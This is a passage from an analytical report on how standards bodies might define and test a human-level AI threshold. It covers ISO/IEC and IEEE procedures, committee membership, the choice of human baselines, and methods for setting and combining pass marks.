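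Two newer projects deal with systems that act. IEEE's *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*, numbered P3777 and approved as a project in December 2025, uses binary measures (an agent completes a task or does not) wherever possible. This would make results easier to reproduce, though someone would still have to decide how many tasks an agent may fail. IEEE's *Standard for Evaluation Methods for the Capabilities of Embodied Intelligence*, numbered P3704, covers robots and includes the physical skills that most cognitive definitions of AGI leave out. Its three "levels" are the parts of the robot, the whole robot and the robot at practical work, so they specify what to test rather than rank how capable a robot is.

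IEEE has finished one scale of this general kind. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue System Capabilities* (2025) sorts the abilities of chatbots and similar systems into cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence and system completeness. Each has five levels, L1 to L5, and an evaluator uses a checklist to decide which level a system has reached. So a standards body can agree on levels of machine "intelligence" when the type of system is narrow enough. Telecommunications engineers have done something similar. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions a recommendation with metrics for rating the intelligence of 5G network equipment and services. (The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications.)

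### The OECD's scale

The official scales that compare AI with people most directly come from outside the standards bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has published AI Capability Indicators designed to measure the abilities of AI and robots against human skills. Nine scales cover abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity and the manipulation of objects. Each has five levels, and the top level describes AI that reproduces the human ability in full.

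An expert group rated the best systems as of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale and explained what a system would need to do to reach the next level. These ratings are almost two years old and predate Astra, so they are poor evidence about current systems.

The structure of the OECD indicators is still useful because it rates each ability separately and ties the top of each scale to human ability. A government that wanted a threshold could require level 5 on all nine scales. It would also need a test method, since the published levels rest on expert judgement and another panel might rate the same system differently. The OECD has no certifiers to apply its levels to individual products.

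### The driving levels as a precedent

Many people who propose levels for AI have the levels of driving automation in mind. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, first published those levels in 2014 as document J3016. The levels describe how a person and an automated driving feature share the driving.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over at the feature's limits |
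|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | the person | the person |
| 1: Driver assistance | the person, with help in either steering or speed | the person |
| 2: Partial | the person, who supervises while the feature handles both steering and speed | the person |
| 3: Conditional | the feature, in certain conditions | the person, when the feature asks |
| 4: High | the feature, in certain conditions | the feature |
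| 5: Full | the feature, wherever a person could drive | the feature |

SAE's levels of driving automation spread because carmakers, regulators and journalists needed common terms and SAE gave the document away. In 2016 the US road safety regulator dropped its own scale and adopted SAE's. ISO later joined SAE in publishing the document, and legislators could refer to a level instead of writing their own definition of a self-driving car.

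The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do, and J3016 sets no requirements for how well the feature does it. A level 4 taxi can crash often and keep its level, and it may drive worse than an attentive person in a level 2 car. Regulators who want evidence of safety have to get it elsewhere. Germany's motor transport authority approved a level 3 feature from Mercedes-Benz in 2021 under a United Nations regulation that has its own performance requirements and tests.

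This limits how useful the precedent is for AGI. SAE could define its levels without measuring driving performance because a car's design determines who is in charge of driving. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, requires a system to match a stated percentage of skilled adults, and a system's design doesn't show whether it does. A scale of human-level AI could spread as fast as SAE's did if it were free and clearly worded. But if developers assigned the levels themselves, as carmakers do, the labels would amount to first-party declarations.

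### From proposal to publication

For a human-level threshold to become an international standard, it would have to pass several votes. In ISO and IEC the voters are national bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and DIN for Germany, and each country has one vote. The voting rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, the shared rulebook of the two organisations. They give special weight to participating members, the national bodies that have undertaken to take an active part in a committee's work. A typical project goes through these stages:

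1. **Proposal.** A national body or another authorised proposer suggests a new standard. In SC 42 the ballot lasts twelve weeks. To succeed, the proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of them must promise experts to work on it.
2. **Working draft.** A working group of experts writes the text. They contribute as individuals and do not cast national votes, so the convenor who leads the group has to judge when it agrees.
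3. **Committee draft.** The national bodies on the committee comment on the text, and the group revises it until the committee's leaders find consensus. If they are in doubt, a two-thirds majority can settle the matter. A committee may skip this stage.
4. **Enquiry.** The text goes to all national bodies as a draft international standard, again for twelve weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons.
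5. **Final draft.** National bodies vote once more, for eight weeks and with the same thresholds. A text that passed the enquiry without technical changes can skip this vote.
6. **Publication.**

If 35 national bodies voted at the enquiry stage and none abstained, it would take nine votes against to stop a draft. China and all seven G7 countries could therefore vote against a definition of AGI and still lose. In practice a committee would hesitate to override them, because consensus also requires that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. National bodies do go ahead over objections on smaller matters. At its October 2024 meeting, SC 42 agreed to open a ballot on a guide to the quality of generative AI output, although Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected and four other countries abstained.

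A vote in ISO can also decide what becomes a standard in Europe. By late 2023, CEN, the general European standards body, had adopted 35% of its standards directly from ISO. CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, had taken 81% of its standards from IEC. The draft amendment to the AI vocabulary is going through the international and European systems in parallel. However, the EU does not have to accept the resulting standards as meeting its laws. The European Commission has ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, doesn't satisfy the EU's AI Act, partly because it deals with risks to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights.

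ITU says a standard usually takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, and ISO's project tracks run for 18, 24 or 36 months. Some projects take longer. Work on 42102, which describes AI systems without grading them, began on 23 August 2023, according to DIN. In October 2024 SC 42 supported a nine-month extension, over the United Kingdom's objection, and moved the publication target to 30 April 2027. The draft reached the enquiry stage in mid-2026, and Germany's public comment period ran until 7 September. If the committee meets its target, the project will have taken 44 months. IEEE took about 40 months to get its scale for dialogue systems from project approval to publication.

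In 16 months, AI systems went from failing almost all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to solving nearly all of them. If a committee wrote today's hardest benchmark into a human-level threshold, the benchmark might no longer distinguish between systems by the time the committee published the standard. It would be safer to put the general requirement in the standard and the tasks in a separate document that a smaller group can update, much as ISO separates the requirements for bicycles from the test methods.

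### One person or one organisation, one vote

Once a working group has a draft, IEEE forms a balloting group to vote on it instead of holding a vote among countries. At least 75% of the group's members must return a ballot for the result to count, and at least 75% of those who vote for or against the draft must approve it. The balloting group answers the objections and votes again if the text changes.

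Who counts as a voter depends on the project. In an individual project, each person has one vote, whoever employs them. In an entity project, the members are organisations, such as companies, universities and government agencies, and each has one vote however many staff it sends. Eight of the twelve new IEEE Computer Society projects that Galpin (2026) listed in May in *The IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter* were entity projects, including one to rate the maturity of AI agents in factories.

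Both methods could distort a vote on AGI. In an individual ballot, a large developer could have many employees among the voters. An entity ballot would limit the developer to one vote, but its investors, cloud suppliers and business customers could each have one too. A researcher without an organisation would have none. A definition that passed an entity ballot would have the backing of most of the organisations that joined the ballot, but these might nearly all be from one industry.

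### Who takes part

SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026 was expected to bring together more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. Countries can also submit observations through their national bodies at each stage. The committee has formal links with outside organisations, including one it approved in 2024 with MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. According to ITU, participation in AI standards is uneven because civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to attend.

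Figures on who the experts work for are scarce. The most recent study of ISO as a whole, from 2004, found that industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. The most detailed recent evidence is about JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which writes standards to support the AI Act. JTC 21 is not drafting a threshold for AGI, but its membership shows who takes part in writing AI standards when the result matters to companies.

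*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one.

The researchers built their list by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They then added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from conference pages and similar sources. They could not confirm every claim of membership, and the list was incomplete, since the European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reported the result as a share of "the 143 members taking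 part", which readers could easily have mistaken for a full count.

Consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on a standards committee, while civil servants gain little from it. Consultants were therefore probably more likely to mention the committee online, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume such a difference. Its method may have overstated their share as a result. However, the list does not show whom the consultants work for, and some may represent the same large firms.

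The committee's secretariat did not answer a request for a list of members. The fullest public reply came from the European Commission, which asks CEN and CENELEC for these standards but does not write them. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that most participants still came from industry. It defended this by saying that the standards are highly technical and need industry's input, and that civil society clearly had more experts on JTC 21 than in work on other safety rules. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups.

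When the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the matter, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that industry was in the majority. The committee's makeup may have changed as it grew (ITU puts it at more than 300 experts). The "independents" category might also include people whom the campaigners counted as consultants, and some members may not have answered. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a private platform and the official list of members gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Companies are therefore probably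 the largest single group on JTC 21, but it is uncertain whether they are a majority.

The figures for national committees are more reliable, and they matter more because the national bodies cast the votes in JTC 21. Each body forms its position in a "mirror committee" at home. A few of these committees publish their membership, which Corporate Europe Observatory counted. Industry had more than half the seats on the French and British committees and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. An officer on one national committee said anonymously that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

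A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting at which people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Giving each country one vote therefore limits the influence of a large country more than that of a multinational.

Consumers and workers have a recognised place in the European system but no vote. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. The consumer body ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) about €366,000, which covers all their standards work, including AI. These organisations can still affect the text. The small-business organisation leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads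 the task group on inclusiveness. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone with an interest in a draft who is based in a member country can also comment during the public enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body. People outside the committee can therefore object to a threshold, but only after its main features have been drafted.

Governments take part in different ways. Singapore's agencies proposed a test method and hosted the international committee. The European Commission has seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21. They advise on the law and review drafts, but they don't write standards or vote. The Commission does, however, make the final decision on whether companies that follow a finished standard are presumed to comply with the AI Act.

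### China's role

China's influence on these committees is visible but smaller than some accounts of a contest over AI standards suggest. Most prominently, the chair of SC 42 came from Huawei. Corporate Europe Observatory described him in January 2025 as a vice president of the company's research and development arm, and found Huawei employees among the leaders of the committee's working groups. But the chair must act in an international capacity and does not cast China's vote, and ANSI, the American standards body, runs the committee's secretariat.

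The other leading posts were spread across many countries. In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 thanked twelve convenors, one of them from China. It also renewed 27 appointments of project editors, who are responsible for the text of a standard. Two of these went to editors from China, and four each to editors from Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Huawei was the only Chinese company that the campaigners found on the European committee, with four current employees among the 143 people.

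At the same meeting, SC 42 considered whether to open a ballot on a framework for describing machine-learning models, with an editor from China. The United Kingdom and the United States objected and seven countries abstained, but SC 42 agreed to open the ballot. There is no sign that the objections were due to the editor's nationality, since the guide to generative AI output had an Indian editor and drew four objections. However, one meeting is too little evidence for a pattern.

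China's part in the IEEE projects is harder to judge. IEEE's project pages name the chairs of the groups behind P3514, P3426, P3777 and P3704, but not the chairs' employers or countries. To tell whether Chinese organisations are leading the work on AI levels, an outsider would need those groups' membership lists and, for any entity project, the list of organisations with a vote.

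## Which humans the system is compared with

A human-level threshold needs humans to compare the system with, whatever unit its definition counts. Those humans are the reference class, and the scores of a sample of them on the same test are the human baseline. Besides the humans and the tasks, a phrase such as "better than the average human" leaves open the conditions of access and effort, as Aguilera Briones notes. Five reference classes come up most often:

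- The median adult scores better than half of all adults and worse than the other half. This class includes people who never studied the subject of the test.
- The well-educated adult, whom Hendrycks and colleagues chose for their definition, has completed a certain level of schooling. A committee would have to say whether that means secondary school or a degree.
- The skilled worker does the task for a living, so the comparison group changes with the task. Testers would compare a system's accounts with those of bookkeepers and its translations with those of translators.
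- The top expert is one of the best people in a field, such as a mathematician in the top 1% of the profession.
- The best human on each task is whoever did that task best, and may be a different person every time. The "Superhuman" level in "Levels of AGI" uses this class.

### How the group changes the verdict

Suppose a system scores 80 on a test that large samples of adults, well-educated adults and experts have also taken. The standard deviation of each group's scores measures how widely they spread around the group's average. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of the group that the system beats depends only on how many standard deviations 80 is above or below that average.

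| Reference class | Average | Standard deviation | Distance of 80 from the average | Percentile of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60 | 15 | 1.33 standard deviations above | 91st |
| Well-educated adults | 70 | 12 | 0.83 above | 80th |
| Experts | 85 | 8 | 0.63 below | 27th |

The developer could correctly announce that its system beats nine adults in ten, and a critic could correctly reply that nearly three-quarters of experts beat the system. If the threshold is the group's median, the same system passes the same test when compared with adults or well-educated adults but fails it when compared with experts.

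A claim can also use the comparison group from a demanding definition but drop the test that went with it. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The phrase "well-educated adult" recalls the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but outperforming such an adult on many tasks is a much weaker condition than the full marks in every domain that their definition requires.

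### The best human on every task

An AI that "can do everything a human can do" could mean one that matches a single person or one that matches all people combined. The second is a much harder standard to meet, because no one has ever been the best in every field. The best tax lawyer, cardiologist and chess player are three different people, and each became the best partly by neglecting the other two subjects. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans are general at all.

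The best human score also depends on how many humans try. In the example, the better of two experts would average about 89.5, and the best of ten would average about 97. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. That baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert's score, and would be harder still with more experts. A standard that used the best human score would therefore have to fix the number of people who try, because otherwise a rival could make the standard harder to meet by recruiting more of them.

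The median has a milder version of the same problem, because few people are above it in every ability. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind write that a system above the sample median in all ten of their cognitive faculties matches at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but if the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one person in eleven would be (again assuming normal distributions).

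Requiring this of a machine may be reasonable, since a buyer of a "general" system would not expect it to fail completely at planning or memory. But calling the requirement average human ability is misleading. A committee could check its rule by applying the whole rule to the people in its own sample. If only 9% of them passed, the rule would describe an unusually well-rounded person.

### What a sound baseline needs

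In 2025 Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist for human baselines, based on research into measurement and AI evaluation, and used it to review 115 baselines in studies of foundation models. They found that the methods were often too weak or too poorly documented to support claims that a model had outperformed humans. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the faults that the review documented: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test questions for humans and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

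Language benchmarks from a few years earlier already had these faults. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, where the best systems beat the human baseline on six of ten language tasks. On one task, the humans had answered only 3% of the questions that the systems answered. The humans' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was unreported for some tasks. Systems had a clear lead on the task that paid $3.60, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay was one reason.

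The benchmark also combined human answers in different ways, averaging individual scores for one task and taking a majority vote for most of the others. If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is correct about 94% of the time. The same five people could therefore provide a baseline of 80% or 94%, and a system that scored 90% would beat only the lower one.

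A sound baseline first requires a sample that resembles the reference class. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often use graduate students, collaborators or online workers because they are easy to recruit. Experts must also be matched to the field being tested, because they are laypeople outside their own. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, matched each participant's expertise to the subfield of the questions. About three-quarters of the participants had doctorates. *AwarenessBench* (2026) recruited high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers as separate groups, so readers can see how much the comparison depends on the group.

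Small samples make the baseline uncertain. If the example above used ten well-educated adults, the 95% margin of error on their average would be about nine points either way, nearly as large as the gap between their average of 70 and the system's 80. With 400 adults, it would be about one point. Extreme thresholds need even larger samples. A random sample of 100 people has more than a one in three chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population. This is why Burnell and colleagues are wary of requiring a system to match the highest human score in a sample, although they consider it a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile. Many published baselines use far fewer than 100 people. *VISTA* (2026), for instance, takes one of its human comparisons from a vision benchmark that tested 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

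Participants also need a reason to try hard and enough time. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark, paid qualified biologists $200 for each task they finished and allowed up to five hours per task. *TasteVal* paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started. Tired people make mistakes that are poor evidence of their ability, so *AwarenessBench*, whose test could take five hours, recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes. Practice matters too, and *VISTA* distinguishes a novice player from one who had studied a game's rules and practised the controls. Someone seeing a test for the first time is a fair comparison for a threshold based on learning but a poor one for a threshold based on skilled work.

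Humans and systems should have the same instructions, answer format and tools. If a system can search the internet during a history test, for example, the test no longer measures what the system remembers. Burnell and colleagues accept that such cases have to be decided individually, but say human participants should at least have the tools that testers expect the system to use.

Language and culture are harder to equalise. According to Romero and colleagues, attempts to write "culture-free" tests have basically failed. They propose to use the whole world's population as the reference class instead of whoever happened to take the test. Since nobody can test a fair sample of humanity on every question, they give a language model the question, a description of the people who took it and the share who answered correctly. The model then estimates what share of all people would succeed. A formula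 converts this share, *p*, into a difficulty level:

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

The base *B* sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

The researchers tested the method by having the model predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's results, and the best versions made only small errors. This is encouraging, but they could check the predictions only for people who had taken one of the tests. The estimates for everyone else depend on what a language model has learned about them, which is a weak basis for a legal threshold, particularly one used to judge language models. The method would be more useful for showing a committee how far its sample might differ from the wider population.

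A certifier can judge a human baseline only if the report describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, requires reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they had. Reports must also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test, and explain why if there is no human baseline. A standard for AGI could adopt this list with few changes.

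### DeepMind's proposed sample and ARC Prize's human tests

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want the sample to include a wide range of people, but also to have the knowledge that this education usually provides. The education requirement excludes a large share of the world's adults and sets a higher standard than the median adult would, though a lower one than a sample of university graduates would.

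The proposal does not specify a country, a language or a sample size. "Demographically representative" could mean representative of the United States, India or the world, and each choice would produce a different baseline. There are no human results yet, so nobody knows how much the choice would matter.

ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public on its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). Participants worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each task they solved. On average, about nine or ten people attempted each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

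The launch announcement by ARC Prize (2025) gives two human scores, an average of 60% and a "human panel" score of 100%. The panel score was guaranteed in advance, because the designers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. It shows, as intended, that people can do the puzzles, but it is not any one person's score. Each participant attempted about 33 test items on average, far fewer than the 120 tasks in the set that ARC Prize uses to score commercial models.

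The selection rule also lets in some very hard tasks by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task and ten people try it, there is a 26% chance that two or more will succeed. *H-ARC* (2024), an independent study of the first ARC-AGI test, found a similar pattern. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one of about ten online participants succeeded, but ARC Prize lists the average human score on that test as 64.2%.

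The 95.0% that OpenAI reported on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026 is therefore far above the average participant and below the panel. Depending on the comparison, one could truthfully call it superhuman or say that it falls short of the human score. The average is the better comparison for a claim about ordinary people, but it is imprecise, because the technical paper gives 75% when it groups the attempts by task and 66% for all attempted test items.

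DeepMind proposes to control who takes the test, whereas ARC Prize mainly chose which tasks to keep. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between performance and participants' occupation, technical experience or mathematical background, so an unrepresentative sample matters less for these puzzles. However, a study held mostly in one city could not detect differences between countries. A test of law, history or medicine would almost certainly show a link between background and performance, so a committee could not copy ARC Prize's recruitment method to set a broader threshold.

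ARC Prize has since changed which humans it compares systems with. In ARC-AGI-3 games, the score depends on how many actions the solver needs compared with people. The original baseline was the second-best human player on each level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, one lucky early choice could decide that player's result, so the foundation switched to the median player. Together, this change and a new cap on level scores raised scores by only half a percentage point at the time.

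According to *VISTA*, the "median player" is the median among only those first-time players who completed the level. In the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and two of the games had only two successful players each. So when ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, it was comparing Astra with a stronger group than the general public. The original baseline, the second-best player, would have been harder to beat than the median, so using it could not have raised the 96% figure and might have lowered it.

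### Whether the baseline should move

Baselines usually assume a person working without AI, which is becoming unusual. *AwarenessBench* banned search engines and chatbots. *ABC-Bench* also banned AI help, and enforced the ban by taking screenshots of participants' work and comparing their answers with those of AI models. By contrast, *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, let its two human participants per task use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The AI agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, but this does not show how it would compare with a person working without AI.

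The case for moving the baseline is strongest when the threshold concerns jobs. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant compares the system with an accountant who has modern software, including AI. If accountants with AI do much better work than AI alone, a system that beats an unaided accountant has not made accountants unnecessary.

A moving baseline defeats the purpose of a threshold of cognitive ability. A person who can use the system could hand in its answers, so the system would have trouble beating that person however capable it became. Each better model would also raise the human score, and the threshold might keep rising indefinitely. Letting people use the system during the comparison would benefit a developer that wanted to avoid legal duties tied to AGI.

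The principle of equal tools does not settle whether the human participants may use AI, because some AI systems can call on other AI systems during a test. *TasteVal* offers a reasonable compromise. Its human experts had the same AI model for writing code as the systems did, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, which were the skills under test. A standard could likewise allow AI help with everything except the ability it measures.

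A standard could also fix the baseline to a date, as forecasters do when they refer to the economic roles of 2025. This is harder for a test than for a list of jobs, because testers need new tasks as old ones leak into training data, and they cannot give the tasks of 2029 to the people of 2025. Later participants may also have lost some skills by relying on AI, which would lower the unaided baseline and make the threshold easier to reach. To detect this, a committee could keep a small set of tasks secret and give it to every new human sample. If scores on those tasks fell, the committee would know that the people had changed and could adjust the baseline.

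## Setting the pass mark

Results from a human sample show a committee how well people do on a test, but the committee still has to decide what score is good enough. Test specialists have published methods for choosing a pass mark since the 1950s, and *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* reports that more than 30 have been proposed.

None of these methods finds a correct score. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, written for the American testing organisation ETS, Zieky and Perie say that no "true" pass mark exists, even for perfectly trained judges using a perfect method. The mark combines the judges' opinions, so another panel will probably choose a different one. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* also says that there is no gold standard and that a mark's credibility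 depends on a rigorous and well-supported process.

In Zieky and Perie's process, a panel of 10 to 15 judges recommends a provisional pass mark, and policymakers adopt or adjust it. A standards committee could do the same, with test specialists and practitioners recommending a mark and the national bodies voting on it.

### Three methods from human testing

The best-known methods are meant to find the score that separates people who deserve to pass from those who don't. In several of them, judges picture a borderline candidate, the weakest person who still deserves to pass.

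William Angoff described one such method in 1971 and credited it to his colleague Ledyard Tucker. It has five steps:

1. The judges agree on what a borderline candidate knows and can do.
2. For each question, each judge estimates how many of 100 borderline candidates would answer correctly. An estimate of 80 adds 0.8 to that judge's total.
3. The judges compare their estimates, explain the highest and lowest, and revise them if they wish.
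4. The organisers add up each judge's estimates. The total is the score that the judge expects a borderline candidate to get.
5. The organisers average the totals to get the pass mark.

Step 3 makes the judges agree more, but it may not make them more accurate. According to *Insights into the Angoff method*, earlier research found that discussion without test results narrowed the spread of the judges' estimates but brought them no closer to the share of candidates who answered correctly.

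In the bookmark method, the organisers give the test to real candidates and arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through them and places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would have less than a two-in-three chance of answering correctly. The organisers then convert the bookmark into a pass mark, using a statistical model that relates ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. This method takes the judges less time than the Angoff method.

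The contrasting-groups method uses real candidates instead of imagined ones. Judges who know the candidates' work, but not their scores, sort them into qualified and unqualified groups. The organisers then calculate the percentage of qualified candidates at each score and smooth out irregularities caused by small numbers. They set the pass mark where the percentage reaches 50, assuming that a wrong pass and a wrong fail do equal harm. Zieky and Perie prefer this method when judges can observe candidates' work, and suggest having at least 100 people in each group.

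### An Angoff example

Suppose four judges use the Angoff method on a test of 100 questions, and their totals are 58, 63, 70 and 77. The pass mark is the mean, 67, so a system that scores 69 passes.

The four totals have a standard deviation of about 8.3. Dividing this by the square root of the number of judges gives a standard error of about 4.1, which estimates how much the mean would vary from one panel of four to another. The system's score is only half a standard error above the mark. If judges' totals follow a normal distribution, a new panel of four would have more than a one in three chance of setting the mark above 69. If the judge who chose 58 had missed the meeting, the other three would have averaged 70, and the system would have failed.

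Twelve judges with the same spread of opinion would reduce the standard error to about 2.4. A larger panel makes the mark more stable, but it can't correct a bias that the judges share. If most of them worked for AI developers, for example, a bigger panel would only measure the developers' view more precisely.

### When the candidate is a machine

Judges find it hard to picture even a borderline human candidate. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that judges may have very different ideas of such a candidate, and *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate the candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. *Angoff anchor statements* points out that judges usually get no guidance beyond being told, for example, to imagine "a minimally acceptable candidate".

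Examiners can draw on the weak students they have taught. Human abilities also tend to go together, so a judge who knows that a student struggles with fractions can guess how the student will do in algebra. Guessing one ability from another may go badly wrong with a system as uneven as GPT-5, which is strong in mathematics but has no long-term memory. Another system could have the opposite profile. Nobody can say which of the two a "barely human-level" system would resemble, so the Angoff judges have nothing to base their estimates on.

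The bookmark method fails for a similar reason. It requires the questions to have the same order of difficulty for every candidate, but a system may solve the hardest proof in the booklet after failing an easy question about something it read an hour earlier, which would leave the judge with no sensible place to put the bookmark.

To use the contrasting-groups method, a committee would need about 100 human-level systems and 100 others. There are too few independent systems for that, since many come from the same few developers. Someone would also have to decide which systems are human-level before there was a pass mark.

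These problems mostly disappear if the candidates used to set the mark are people. Employers could sort bookkeepers into competent and not yet competent, the organisers could find the score that separates the two groups, and the system could then take the same test. A committee could also do without the imagined candidate. Zieky and Perie advise that if judges can best express their standard by referring to a particular group, such as "at least as good as the average C student", they should set the mark in those terms. Human-level AI is a standard of this kind, so the pass mark can be a percentile of the human baseline, and the judges only have to choose which one.

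Borrowing a pass mark from an existing exam is less safe. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) compared language models with the 70% pass mark of some professional exams and treated a pass as a sign of performance comparable to that of a minimally qualified human. But examiners chose that mark for people, who bring untested abilities to the job, such as remembering what a client said last week. A "minimally qualified" person can also be better than most candidates. In figures the paper cites, only 233 of 691 people passed. Other exams in the study have no fixed pass mark, because examiners adjust it to the difficulty of each version.

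Judges need to know how people perform. Zieky and Perie observe that nobody would require students to run a mile in three minutes, because everyone knows roughly how fast people run. Showing the judges how current AI models score is riskier, because a judge with a stake in a developer could work out which mark that developer's model would pass. A committee should therefore show its judges the human results, but no model's score until the mark is fixed.

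In *Standard setting anchor statements*, Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021) propose that judges consider how important it is for candidates to know what each question tests, instead of imagining a borderline candidate. They had groups of seven and eight judges set marks for the same two tests by this method and by Angoff's. The method suits a safety threshold, because a committee can say which mistakes a system must not make. It suits a human-level threshold less well, because people may be bad at some important tasks, which could put the pass mark above what most humans score.

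### Combining the domains

If the test covers several domains, the committee also needs a rule for combining the results. An average lets strengths offset weaknesses. A minimum requires the system to reach a set score in every domain. A geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is stricter than an average but less strict than a minimum.

| Scores in ten domains | Average | Lowest score | Geometric mean |
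|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in all ten | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 in nine, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in nine, 1 in one | 90.1 | 1 | 63 |
| 100 in nine, 50 in one | 95 | 50 | 93 |

A system that is good at everything and one that completely lacks an ability can have the same average score. Zieky and Perie think letting strengths make up for weaknesses makes sense in many school subjects, but not in a language test, where reading English very well shouldn't make up for being unable to speak it. Memory and planning seem more like language skills than school subjects in this respect.

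The geometric mean is 0 if any score is 0, but it jumps when that score rises even slightly. Raising the worst score from 0 to 1 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 63, although one mark out of 100 shows almost no ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies all these kinds of average to the ten-domain AGI scores. GPT-5 gets 58 by the ordinary average, 16 by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also have been 0. It is 16 because the formula replaces any zero with one millionth. Replacing zeros with one hundredth would give about 40. A contract that used a geometric mean would have to state this constant, and the parties could easily argue over it.

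The paper's own measure averages results over a range of rules from lenient to strict, giving scores of 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. This is a reasonable way to track progress but would make a poor pass rule, because few readers could tell what a system that scores 24 might lack.

A minimum in every domain is much easier to understand, but it makes chance failures more likely. Suppose a system is good enough in all ten domains and has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it would wrongly fail about four times in ten. To have a 95% chance overall, it would need about a 99.5% chance on each test. The problem is smaller if the results are correlated, but the least reliable test still strongly affects the verdict.

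Allowing a second try in each domain would raise the 60% to about 98%. But it would also help systems that should fail. A system with a 30% chance of passing a test by luck would have a 51% chance with two tries. Longer tests are a better remedy because they make it less likely both that a qualified system fails and that an unqualified one passes.
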